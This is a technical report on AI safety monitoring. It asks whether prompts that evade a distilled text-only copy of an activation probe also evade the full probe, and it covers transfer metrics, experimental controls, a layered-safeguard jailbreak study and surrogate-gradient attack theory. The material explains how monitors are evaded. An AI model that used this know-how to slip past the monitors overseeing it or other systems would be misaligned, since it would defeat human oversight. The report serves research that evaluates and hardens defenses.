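# Does evading a distilled monitor also evade the full model's probe?

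## Probes, distilled monitors and what evading them means

An activation probe is a small classifier that scores some property of a text, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Its input is a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes while processing the text. A distilled monitor is a detector trained to reproduce the scores of another detector that takes more compute to run. A company that serves language models may use both, and then it matters whether harmful content that evades the monitor would also have evaded the original detector.

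Suppose a provider serves one very large model and several small ones. It has trained a good probe on the large model, but most requests go to the small models, and running the large model on all of them to get activations for the probe would take more compute than answering them. The provider therefore trains a compact text classifier to predict the probe's score from the words alone. This copy screens all the traffic, and only the requests it flags go through the large model to be scored by the full probe. The full probe never scores anything the copy lets through. This loses little if attacks that evade the copy nearly always evade the full probe too. If they rarely do, the full probe would have caught most of the attacks the copy misses.

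### How a probe raises an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer the token has a vector of activations, often several thousand numbers long. A linear probe has one weight for each of those numbers. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

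score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector, w is the vector of weights and b is the constant. The logit is w · h + b, the total before it is squeezed into a score between 0 and 1. To fit the probe, engineers run the language model on labeled texts and record the activations. They then adjust w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until harmful texts score near 1 and harmless ones near 0.

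The score depends only on the component of the activation that lies along w, as Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. This matters for evasion because moving the activation in any direction perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged. A layer of width 4,096 has 4,095 independent directions of this kind.

A text has many tokens but the provider needs one decision, so a monitor has to pool information across tokens. The simplest method, used in *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025), is to average the activation vectors and apply the probe to the average. However, a short harmful passage in a very long document barely changes that average. Partly for this reason, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the Google work behind the probes on its Gemini models,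 tests taking the highest-scoring token instead, but a single token with an unusually high score can then cause a false alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the probe that Anthropic runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, takes an intermediate approach, averaging the logits over 16 consecutive tokens during training and keeping a running average in deployment. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares six pooling rules and finds that reading only the last token does consistently badly, while the plain mean comes close to the best learned weightings.

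An alarm goes off when the pooled score crosses a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold by choosing an acceptable rate of false positives, which are harmless inputs that set off the alarm, and accepting the detection rate that results. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with a chatbot. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, allow alarms on up to 5% of a deliberately difficult set of benign agent transcripts. At that setting, their probe catches 93.1% of the harmful chunks in their test transcripts, compared with 72.7% for a second language model that reads the text. They plot the score for one harmful request token by token. It starts near zero and climbs as the request unfolds, and the alarm goes off at the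 first token above the threshold. Their probe is a small recurrent network of about 350,000 parameters that carries a summary of earlier tokens forward. The term "probe" now includes nonlinear models like this one.

### Learning from scores instead of labels

Distillation trains a student monitor on the scores that a teacher monitor, which uses more compute, gives to a set of inputs. An ordinary classifier would instead learn from labels that mark each input as harmful or harmless.

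Ferrao and Kumar (2026), in *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*, give a clean example. Their teacher, the language model Kimi K3, reads a record of what an AI agent did and returns a probability p that the record shows harmful behaviour. Their students, with 4 and 27 billion parameters, read the same record and return a score s. Training minimises

L = −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s)

which is smallest when s equals p. Put the true label, 0 or 1, in place of p, and this becomes the standard loss for training on labels.

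Distillation and training on labels differ when the teacher is unsure or wrong. Suppose a record is harmful and the teacher gives it 0.6. Training on labels pushes the student's score towards 1, while distillation pushes it towards 0.6 and penalises anything higher. If the teacher gives the record 0.1, distillation trains the student to let it through. Ferrao and Kumar dropped every training record on which the teacher's verdict contradicted the label, which cut the set from 8,688 to 7,836. Their students were therefore not trained on the teacher's outright mistakes, though they still learned its uncertainty. Other methods combine the two kinds of target. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026), on detecting the step at which a model's reasoning goes wrong, trains its student on a weighted sum of true labels and soft teacher scores. How closely such a student copies the teacher presumably depends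 on the weight.

Soft scores make some students more accurate, but not all. They raised the average performance of Ferrao and Kumar's 4-billion-parameter student on unfamiliar benchmarks from 0.716 to 0.792, on a measure where 1 is perfect and only false-positive rates up to 20% count. For the 27-billion-parameter student, they made almost no difference on those benchmarks, and labels worked better on the validation set. Cunningham and colleagues, who distilled a large classifier into a probe, found that soft scores and ordinary labels worked about equally well.

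Accuracy is the wrong measure for evasion, because two students can catch the same share of harmful inputs and miss different ones. Training a student on the teacher's scores gives us a specific reason to expect it to miss what the teacher misses. That reason doesn't apply to an independent student, which has the same design but learned only from the original labels, although shared training data might still produce shared mistakes.

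Accuracy also differs from fidelity, which is how closely the student's scores match the teacher's. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small safety classifier trained on labels from Llama Guard 3, a moderation model with 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 was the best of the candidate teachers, with a macro-F1 of 0.517. (Macro-F1 averages, over all the categories of harm, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms; 1 is perfect.) A perfect copy would also score 0.517. The builders did not use the teacher to label their test set, because the results would then have measured only agreement with the teacher. High fidelity is useful in a low-compute replacement for the teacher, but it may make the student worse at catching what the teacher missed.

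### What the copy saves

Probes are popular mainly because they take almost no compute to run. A linear probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 2 × layers × width operations per token. For a model with 46 layers of width 4,096, that is roughly 377,000 operations. A separate language model used as a classifier needs about two operations per parameter per token, so one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many as the probe. McKenzie and colleagues put the reduction in compute at around a million times relative to the language-model monitors they tested. Since most requests are harmless, a separate monitor that is always on spends most of its compute on harmless requests. In live serving with 64 simultaneous users, Alfano and colleagues found that running a probe on its own graphics processor reduced output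 speed by 0.6%.

A distilled copy of a probe saves computation when the full model has not already processed the text. The probe's 377,000 operations cover only the last step, and assume that the full model has already run because the provider needed its answer anyway. Otherwise, using the probe also requires a pass through the full model, which takes about 200 billion operations per token for a model with 100 billion parameters. A text-reading student with 100 million parameters needs about 200 million, a thousandth as many.

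But when the full model is running anyway, that student costs about 500 times as much as the probe. A text-only copy therefore makes economic sense for traffic that a smaller model answers, requests that the provider wants to screen before the large model starts, or transcripts from elsewhere. On the large model's own conversations, the provider can simply run the probe. Distillation can save money there only by replacing some other monitor, usually a separate language model, and "distilled" then has a different meaning.

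### What "distilled" can refer to

In this report's title, as in the opening example, the teacher is a probe on the full model, and the student is a smaller monitor that never receives the full model's activations. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, used the same setup to answer multiple-choice questions. They trained a probe on the activations of all 28 layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, then trained an 86-million-parameter text model to match the probe's predictions. The loss gave a weight of 0.7 to matching the probe and 0.3 to matching the correct answers. They divided the probe's and student's logits by 2 (a "temperature" of 2), which made confident predictions less extreme so that the student could also learn from the smaller probabilities. On a set of algebra word problems, the probe chose the right answer 52% of the time,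 against 45% for the large model's own replies, so the probe was a better teacher than those replies would have been. No published experiment seems to have taken such a pair, built to detect harm, and measured how often evading one means evading the other.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence that a monitor can do without the activations. Its monitors predicted whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in a tool's output. Some monitors read the activations of the original run. Others read activations that the same model produced from an altered transcript, such as a paraphrase or the same words in a different chat format. Monitors using the original activations scored higher every time, but by at most 0.014 over the best alternative, in AUROC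 (the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one). So most of the signal could be recovered from what the conversation said. The advantage was larger, though, on cases where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour. A distilled copy could therefore match the original monitor very well on average and still do worse on the cases where the internal computation matters most. The evidence is indirect because even the monitors given altered transcripts read activations from the large model, which a text-only student would not have.

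The term distillation is also used when the probe is the student. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to predict the soft scores of a full classifier, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 itself. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, do something similar under the name Guard Distillation. Llama Guard 3 labels each exchange as safe or unsafe, and a probe learns to predict that label from the monitored model's activations. The probes copied the labels well, with an AUROC of 96.5% on one dataset and 88.6% on another. This reverses the case in the report's title, because the monitor that needs less compute reads activations and the one that needs more reads text. The underlying question is still whether a student that learns a teacher's judgements from a different kind of input also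 misses the same cases, and this can be tested. There is also more practical experience with this version than with any other.

A probe can also be used on a distilled language model, in which case no monitor copies another. Tsatsos took probes for harmful requests from four base models and applied them, with w and b unchanged, to successors that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning those base models on about 800,000 examples curated with its R1 reasoning model. "Distilled" here means trained on another model's outputs; the successors are the same size as their bases. Fine-tuning had rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only about 0.01 in either direction on XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless requests contain alarming words. These probes were not attacked, but the result gives a reason to think that related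 models represent harmfulness in roughly the same place. If they do, an input that hides its harmfulness from a probe on one model may also hide it from a probe on a related model.

### What counts as evasion

Here, evasion means that content or behaviour stays harmful while the monitor's score falls below its alarm threshold. An attacker who rewords a request until the score is low enough, but then gets a vague or useless answer, has not evaded the monitor.

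This matters because disguising requests and answers tends to make a model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two kinds of disguise affected Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. In their attack tests, they had language models grade each response against a checklist for the question, and counted it as harmful only if it scored at least half as high as a response from a model without safeguards. That threshold is arbitrary, but an experiment on evasion needs one. Otherwise it will count attacks that no longer produce harmful answers as successes, perhaps more often against one monitor than the other.

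The word "falls" in the definition matters because monitors also miss many cases when nobody is trying to fool them. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%, and their best language-model monitor caught 55%. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same thresholds caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in another collection, which were simply written differently. Lowering the threshold or adding training data may fix these ordinary misses. A first filter can use a lower threshold because a false alarm there leads to some extra computation and does not block a user.

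A change to a harmful text evades a monitor if the monitor flags the original but not the changed version, and the changed version is equally harmful. If an experimenter doesn't check that the original was flagged and counts every low score on harmful text as evasion, a weak teacher will appear to share nearly all of its student's failures, when it was already missing those cases before any change.

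An attacker who optimises an input searches for different words and leaves the model and both monitors unchanged. A text-only copy scores those words directly, while the full probe scores the activations that the large model computes from them. Training, by contrast, changes the model's weights, so the same words can produce different activations. This can happen when a developer adds a probe's score to the training objective as a penalty, as the experiments in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) do. The full probe's score can then drop on the same text, but the text-only copy's score will not change because it does not use the large model's activations.

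## How to measure whether evasion carries over

An experimenter can measure whether evasion carries over by collecting harmful inputs that evade one monitor and finding what share of them also evade the other. Image classification researchers call this share the fooling rate, and *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) lists it as the most popular measure of transfer. The rate is hard to interpret because two monitors can share mistakes for many reasons besides one having been distilled from the other.

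### The transfer rate and φ

To keep out ordinary misses, *LOTOS* (2024), which introduces a method for training groups of classifiers to resist attack, counts only inputs that both classifiers got right beforehand, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the same definition. Applied to two monitors, it gives

transfer rate from student to teacher = P(teacher misses x′ | student misses x′, and both flagged x)

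Here x is a harmful text, x′ is the equally harmful version that the search found, and the vertical bar means "given that". Swapping "student" and "teacher" gives the transfer rate in the other direction. Measuring that rate takes a separate experiment because the search has to target the teacher.

Some earlier work measured the share of all attempts that fooled both models. That share depends on how good the search is as well as how often evasion carries over. Suppose a search evades the student on 50% of its attempts, and 30% of those successes also evade the teacher. Then 15% of all attempts evade both. A weaker search that evades the student on 10% of its attempts would give 3%, even with the same conditional rate of 30%.

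The two directions can give very different answers about the same pair of monitors. Suppose that, of 1,000 harmful inputs, the student misses 100, the teacher misses 50, and 40 of these are the same inputs. Then the teacher misses 40% of what the student misses, while the student misses 80% of what the teacher misses. The correlation φ (phi) describes the overlap with one number that is the same in both directions:

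φ = (m_both − m_S × m_T) / √(m_S(1 − m_S) × m_T(1 − m_T))

m_S and m_T are the shares of harmful inputs that the student and the teacher miss, and m_both is the share that both miss. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to two lists that have a 1 for each miss and a 0 for each catch. It is 0 when the misses are statistically independent, and in this example it is 0.54. (Rearranged, the formula gives the joint miss rate, which determines how much protection a second monitor adds.)

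φ can reach 1 only if both monitors miss equally often. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, the most it can be is 0.69, so 0.54 is a large overlap. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of rule-based and language-model checks on the actions of AI agents, reports φ divided by its ceiling for this reason. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes another measure of overlapping mistakes that corrects for chance and takes the models' probabilities into account.

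A positive φ is weak evidence that one monitor inherited its blind spots from the other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained linear probes on 15 open-weight language models to tell true claims from false ones, then checked whether probes on different models accepted the same false claims. For the simplest kind of probe, φ averaged 0.28, even though nobody was attacking the probes and none had been trained to imitate another. The probes in each pair were trained on the same examples, but this explains little of the overlap. Training them on separate halves of the data lowered φ by only 0.043 for logistic-regression probes and did not lower it for the simplest kind.

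Another likely cause is that some cases are harder than others. Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, found that such programs do not fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty between cases are enough to produce this result. Correcting for difficulty afterwards is hard. Yang's estimates of how much of the overlap between language-model judges came from difficult cases ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how the analysis scored difficulty and defined a miss. An experiment on distillation therefore needs comparison groups from the start.

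### What a raw transfer rate includes

Suppose a search finds 1,000 harmful inputs that evade a distilled student, and 300 of them also evade the teacher. The raw transfer rate of 30% probably overstates how much the student has copied the teacher's blind spots. The teacher ordinarily misses 5% of harmful inputs, so it would probably have missed about 50 of the 1,000 unmodified.

The experimenter then trains an independent student and runs the same search against it. Of 1,000 inputs that evade the independent student, 220 also evade the teacher. This student learned nothing from the teacher, so distillation cannot explain its 22%, and at most 8 of the 30 percentage points can come from distillation. Another 5 are ordinary misses, and the other 17 come from what the teacher shares with any monitor of this design trained for this task. The strict definition drops inputs that the teacher missed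 before the change, which would remove the 5 points but leave the 17.

With 1,000 inputs in each group, the 8-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 12 points. With 100 in each group, the interval would be about −4 to 20, so we couldn't tell whether distillation had any effect.

The two students also need to be about equally hard to evade. If the independent student is weaker, smaller changes will evade it, and smaller changes are presumably less likely to evade the teacher too. The difference in strength would then look like an effect of distillation. This is a real risk, because soft scores made Ferrao and Kumar's smaller student more accurate. An experimenter can reduce the problem by comparing students with similar detection rates at the same false-positive rate, and by training several of each kind from different random starting points.

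Experiments on ordinary classifiers have used further comparisons like these. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) tests distilled and independent students on images made to fool the teacher, and then on images made to fool an unrelated network. If the second set also fooled the distilled student unusually often, the student would be fragile in general. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) includes a "random control distillation" group as well as independent students, which helps separate the influence of a particular teacher from the effects of the training method.

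Some inputs might evade the teacher even if the search had ignored monitors. To count them, the experimenter runs the search against the language model with no monitor, aiming only for a harmful answer, and then scores the results with the teacher. If 22% of these inputs also evaded the teacher, attacking the independent student would have contributed nothing to transfer, because the changes that produce a harmful answer would already hide the request from the teacher that often.

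The condition with no monitor also shows how much an attack gains from having many tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that made the answers very varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods, also with about 50 tries, though it used a different judge. Repeated tries affect transfer in the same way. If each input that evades the student has a 5% chance of evading the teacher, an attacker who tries 50 of them has a 92% chance of at least one success, assuming the tries are independent. Since the same two monitors can produce either figure, every group in an experiment needs the same number of tries and the same rule for counting success.

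Labels for harm also need to be equally reliable in every group. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful answers half the time, and an automated judge correctly labels about 80% of each system's answers. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes mostly false positives on one system and mostly false negatives on the other. Inputs that evade a distilled student might lead to different kinds of answers than inputs that evade an independent student, and an error of this size could easily create or hide a gap of 8 points. A failed attack can also make a monitor seem better than it is. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) guards against this by measuring a probe's alarm rate only on samples that a judge labels harmful.

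The definition of a miss can matter just as much. The checks in Yang's study could block an action, allow it or send it to a human for review, and counting "review" as a miss instead of a catch reversed five conclusions. The same question comes up when a student passes suspicious inputs to a teacher, where passing an input on counts as a catch only if the teacher then flags it.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, point out that a large change can damage an image so badly that many classifiers get it wrong, whether or not they share a weakness. Their main test therefore allows each pixel to change by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255. Text has a similar problem but no equally simple limit, so experimenters have to check that the changed version is still as harmful. Wang and colleagues also divide the success rate of transferred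 attacks by that of direct attacks on the target. If transferred attacks evade a monitor 10% of the time and direct attacks only 20%, transfer is low mainly because the monitor is hard to evade at all.

Finally, these searches make random choices, so two runs against the same target will find different inputs and succeed on different requests. The experimenter has to repeat the search against the same target to measure this variation. If the results of two runs against the same model have a φ of 0.6, a φ of 0.6 between two monitors is not evidence of a special connection between them.

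### Seven safeguards and a missing baseline

*Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used repeated searches and a condition with no safeguard as controls. None of its seven safeguards is a distilled copy of another, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of distillation. But two of them are probes on the same network, one reading an early layer and the other a middle layer, and the results show how much the controls can change the interpretation.

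The other five safeguards are a filter that blocks improbable text, a statistic for detecting unusual tokens, a guard model with 8 billion parameters that classifies text, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and an "aggregator" that answers several altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority result. Alotaibi and colleagues tested them with 100 harmful requests, which they call behaviours, on two language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. An automated search looked for fluent prompts that would breach a safeguard, meaning that they got past it and still drew a harmful answer. Each search ran three times with different random seeds, and a separate model graded the answers.

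They measured three things. The first was whether an attacker who targets each safeguard separately, with different prompts, can reach the same behaviours. The second was whether the safeguards miss the same prompt, which they tested by giving every safeguard the prompts found in all the searches. The third was whether an attacker who targets the assembled stack can beat all its safeguards at once. These results can differ. An attacker might get instructions for a phishing scam past either of two monitors using different prompts, while no single prompt gets past both. Calculating the transfer rate therefore requires results for individual prompts, not just a list of reachable behaviours.

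On Vicuna, the reachable behaviours overlapped a great deal, but this does not show that the safeguards share many weaknesses. Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, φ ran from 0.488 to 0.646. When Alotaibi and colleagues ran the same search repeatedly against Vicuna with no safeguard, φ between runs averaged 0.620. The largest excess over this baseline was 0.026, for the two probes, which is too small to mean anything because the three estimates behind the baseline differed by up to 0.094. Most of the disagreement between runs came from the search, since regrading the same answers gave a φ of 0.926.

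An earlier version of the study, which lacked this baseline, reported φ between 0.30 and 0.75 for 15 pairs and attributed the overlap to the language model that all the safeguards protect. But its searches shared a stream of random numbers. When two safeguards had no effect on a search, the search ran identically against both, so the safeguards appeared to fail together. The revised study gives each search its own random seed and no longer finds support for the original explanation.

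The safeguards do not fail independently, partly because some behaviours were much easier to elicit than others, whichever safeguard was in place. Adjusting for how often each behaviour succeeded with no safeguard lowered the average correlation between two safeguards' failures (φ) from 0.585 to 0.171. The two probes, which were the most likely to share mistakes, had the highest adjusted φ of the 15 pairs, at 0.268. That figure is small and uncertain, and the early-layer probe turned out to be partly a topic detector, since it separated two collections of harmless text better than it separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

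The overlap was even greater when every safeguard received the same prompts, because most of the safeguards had almost no effect on them. The table gives the results for Vicuna. Its last column is the correlation between breaches with the safeguard and breaches with no safeguard, so a value of 1 means the safeguard made no difference.

| Safeguard | Plain harmful requests blocked | Optimised prompts blocked, of 800 | φ with no safeguard |
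|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter | 0% | 0 | 1.000 |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0 | 1.000 |
| Unusual-token statistic | 0% | 7 | 0.981 |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 30 | 0.942 |
| Refusal prompt | does not block | 0 | 0.645 |
| Aggregator | does not block | 0 | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 98% | 786 | 0.071 |

Alotaibi and colleagues then made a transfer matrix, which gives each safeguard's breach rate on the prompts from each search. Excluding the guard model, prompts breached the safeguard they were made for 71.7% of the time and other safeguards 69.5% of the time. Transfer was this high mostly because the safeguards had changed nothing, so an attack had little to adapt to. For example, prompts made for the middle-layer probe had a breach rate of 73% both against the early-layer probe and with no safeguard.

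The two probes also show why the teacher's ordinary miss rate matters. By the plain fooling rate, evasion carried over from the middle-layer probe to the early-layer probe 100% of the time, because the early-layer probe blocked none of the 800 prompts. But that probe had blocked only 21 of the 100 plain requests. The strict definition would exclude at least 79 of the 100 behaviours from the calculation, and the few left would give a very rough estimate.

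The middle-layer probe was a much better detector, with an AUROC of 0.93 on unmodified requests, but on Vicuna it blocked none of the 300 prompts optimised against it. On Llama-2 it blocked 49%, apparently because the search struggled with Llama-2 itself. In a closer analysis of 100 final prompts, Alotaibi and colleagues count 48 blocks, all on behaviours for which the search had failed to find an evading prompt. Even with no safeguard, the attack had succeeded on only 1 of those 48 behaviours. The block rate therefore reflected the search's failures more than the probe's strength. An experimenter who compared a student on one model with a teacher on the other could mistake the search's difficulty with Llama-2 for a difference between the monitors.

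Combining the two probes did not help. On Vicuna, the search succeeded on 75% of attempts when it targeted both at once, compared with 73% for the better probe alone, a difference well within the noise. Counting the behaviours on which both probes had failed when targeted separately would have predicted only 67%. Stacking the six safeguards other than the guard model helped somewhat, with a breach rate of 57% compared with 65% for the best of them alone, though the same method had predicted 47%. The full stack of seven let through 2%, about the same as the guard model alone at 3%, and refused 83% of a set of harmless requests written to match the harmful ones.

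How strong an individual safeguard appears depends on the attack. In a second set of searches, a language model rewrote the prompts after reading the replies. It tried about a thirtieth as many candidates and did worse against six of the safeguards, but the success rate against the guard model rose from 3% to 19%. The overlap between safeguards again stayed close to the baseline, which was now 0.296. No pair exceeded it by more than 0.030, so no pair stood out under either kind of search. Anyone reporting a transfer rate between a student and a teacher would also need to name the search used.

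The experiment has other limits that matter for present-day monitors. Both language models date from 2023 and have only 7 billion parameters, and every request was a single message. The transfer matrix comes from one run of each search, so we can't estimate how much its entries would vary between runs. On Llama-2, the attack with no safeguard succeeded on only about 15% of behaviours, and the three estimates of the baseline (0.504, 0.237 and 0.171) vary too much to be useful for comparison.

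The same difficulty would affect an experiment on a very good teacher and student. φ is undefined if one monitor never misses, and a transfer rate based on a handful of evasions is mostly noise. Alotaibi and colleagues suggest two quick checks with no safeguard in place before starting. The attack should sometimes succeed, and the model should answer at least some harmless requests. For a distilled pair, it would also make sense to check that the teacher flags most of the original harmful inputs and that the search evades the student often enough to give a usable sample.

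## Why fooling a copy can fool the original

The simplest reason to expect transfer is that distillation trains the student to give the same scores as the teacher. If their scores nearly match, the two monitors will flag nearly the same inputs, so an input that evades the student should also evade the teacher. But training may not achieve this match, and the argument holds only if the scores match on the inputs that an attacker's search reaches.

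### When close scores guarantee transfer

Let s(x) and t(x) be the student's and the teacher's scores for an input x, and let τ be the teacher's alarm threshold. Assume that the two scores differ by at most ε for every input in some region, such as all the rewordings of a request that keep it equally harmful. If an input in that region has s(x) < τ − ε, then

t(x) ≤ s(x) + ε < (τ − ε) + ε = τ

and the teacher misses it too. With a threshold of 0.5 and a largest gap of 0.05, an input that gets 0.40 from the student can get at most 0.45 from the teacher. The proof makes no assumption about how either monitor works, so it covers text as well as images. Swapping s and t proves the reverse direction.

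An input that only just evades the student may not evade the teacher. A student score of 0.48 is below the threshold, but the teacher's score could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.53. An attacker who stops searching as soon as the student's score falls below the threshold will often end up with such an input. Similarly, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) note in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that inputs to other classifiers are more likely to fool the target if the surrogate (the model the attacker searches against in place of the target) gets them wrong with high confidence.

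A provider who knew ε could remove the band by setting the student's threshold at τ − ε, here 0.45. Every harmful input that got past the student would then have got past the teacher too, so the student would miss nothing the teacher would have caught. But it would pass on some inputs that the teacher scores as low as 0.40.

Recent theory has kept the same structure. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) bounds the risk on the target by the risk on the surrogates plus a measure of how much the surrogates and target disagree on adversarial inputs. The bound in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses the largest difference between the surrogate's and target's losses near the adversarial input. Close agreement on ordinary inputs does not guarantee that either of these quantities is small.

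### Average agreement and the worst case

Engineers usually measure fidelity as the average gap between the student's and teacher's scores on inputs like those in the training set, but the proof depends on the largest gap anywhere in the region, which can be much larger. If the scores differ by 0.01 on 999 inputs and by 0.60 on one, the average gap is about 0.011, which looks excellent. But on that one input the student might give 0.30 and the teacher 0.90, so an attacker who found it would have evaded only the student.

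Searching for inputs that evade the student will turn up inputs that also evade the teacher more often than chance would, even if the attacker knows nothing about the teacher. The student's logit is the teacher's logit plus an error, so a low student logit can come from either one. Suppose the teacher's logit has a standard deviation of 2 across rewordings of one request, and the student's error is independent of it with a standard deviation of 1. If both follow a normal distribution, the teacher's logit accounts on average for 2² / (2² + 1²), or 80%, of any drop in the student's logit. If a rewording's student logit is 2.5 below the mean, its teacher logit will be about 2 below the mean, which may well be enough to evade both.

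If the teacher's logit instead varies by only 0.5, perhaps because rewording has little effect on it, the share falls to 20%, and the same drop of 2.5 on the student corresponds to a drop of only 0.5 on the teacher. The student's errors are as large as before, but evasion carries over less because they now make up most of the variation the search can exploit.

Distilled students can differ from their teachers even when a perfect copy is possible. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested this by giving the student the same design as its teacher. With a small network for handwritten digits and up to about 700,000 extra images, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. With a larger network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, agreement was far below 99%, even after they added synthetic images. Giving the student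 more capacity hardly helped, and fidelity was also low on a text task using film reviews. One cause was that the training data could not distinguish a faithful student from an unfaithful one. Another was that training failed to find the match, so student and teacher disagreed even on the data used for distillation. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also copied networks into students of the same design, and fidelity always fell short of 100%.

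High agreement can also overstate how closely a student copies its teacher. Stanton and colleagues point out that a classifier with 95% accuracy must agree with one of 75% accuracy on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither was distilled from the other. They therefore compared each student with another student trained by a different teacher.

A monitor's single score is presumably easier to copy than 100 class probabilities. But a text-only student of a probe has neither the teacher's design nor its activations, so a perfect copy may not exist.

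Testing can't establish the largest gap either. If a provider checks 3,000 random rewordings and finds no gap above 0.05, it can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of rewordings have a larger one. An attacker who tries 100,000 could still find 100 of them, and would keep the ones with low student scores.

### Following the student's gradient

Many attacks on image classifiers use gradients. The gradient of a score is the set of rates at which the score changes with each number in the input. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the score fastest. An attacker who cannot compute the teacher's gradient may use the student's instead, and Demontis and colleagues worked out how much weaker this makes the attack.

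Write ∇s and ∇t for the two gradients, ‖∇s‖ and ‖∇t‖ for their lengths, and r for the length of the step. A step against the student's gradient is δ = −r ∇s / ‖∇s‖. For a small step, the change in the teacher's score is approximately the dot product of δ and ∇t:

change in t ≈ −r (∇s · ∇t) / ‖∇s‖ = −r × ‖∇t‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradients. A step of the same length against the teacher's own gradient would change the score by −r × ‖∇t‖. The cosine is therefore the share of the direct attack's effect that carries over, and a cosine of 0.3 gives 30%.

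For example, suppose the teacher's logit is 1 (a score of 0.73) and its gradient has length 5. A step of 0.4 along the teacher's own gradient lowers the logit by 2, which brings the score to 0.27, well below a threshold of 0.5. If the cosine between the student's and teacher's gradients is 0.3, the same step along the student's gradient lowers the logit by only 0.6, and the score of 0.60 is still above the threshold. To reach the threshold, the attacker would need a step 3.3 times as long as in the direct attack, and the approximation gets worse over longer steps.

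A cosine of 0.3 is still far above chance, since two unrelated directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. If the cosine is negative, the step that lowers the student's score raises the teacher's.

Surrogate-gradient attacks rely on the student's gradient pointing roughly the same way as the teacher's throughout the search. They fail if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, or if the teacher's score is so flat that small changes barely affect it. They can also fail partway through, when a direction that at first lowered the teacher's score stops doing so.

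Nearly identical scores do not guarantee similar gradients. For example, a student's score could be the teacher's plus a ripple with an amplitude of 0.01 and a wavelength of 0.01. The scores would never differ by more than 0.01, but the ripple's slope would reach about 6. A teacher whose score falls from 1 to 0 over one unit of distance has an average slope of 1, so the student's gradient would mostly reflect the ripple. The margin proof still holds, so any input far enough below the threshold on the student also evades the teacher. But a search that follows the student's gradient may get stuck in one of the ripple's dips before it finds such an input.

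### Vulnerability, alignment and variance

Demontis and colleagues identified three factors that affect transfer. The first is the length of the target's gradient, which measures how vulnerable the target is to small input changes, whatever surrogate the attacker uses. The second is how well the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's, measured by the cosine between them. The third is the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attack point when the surrogate is retrained on fresh samples of the same data. If the variance is high, the low point that the search found was probably an accident of one training sample, and another model is unlikely to share it.

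The cosine between the two gradients is the same in both directions, so to first order, any difference between student-to-teacher and teacher-to-student transfer must come from something else, such as the gradients' lengths or how far above its threshold each monitor scores the original input. A very vulnerable teacher will also share many evasions with any reasonably aligned student, distilled or not.

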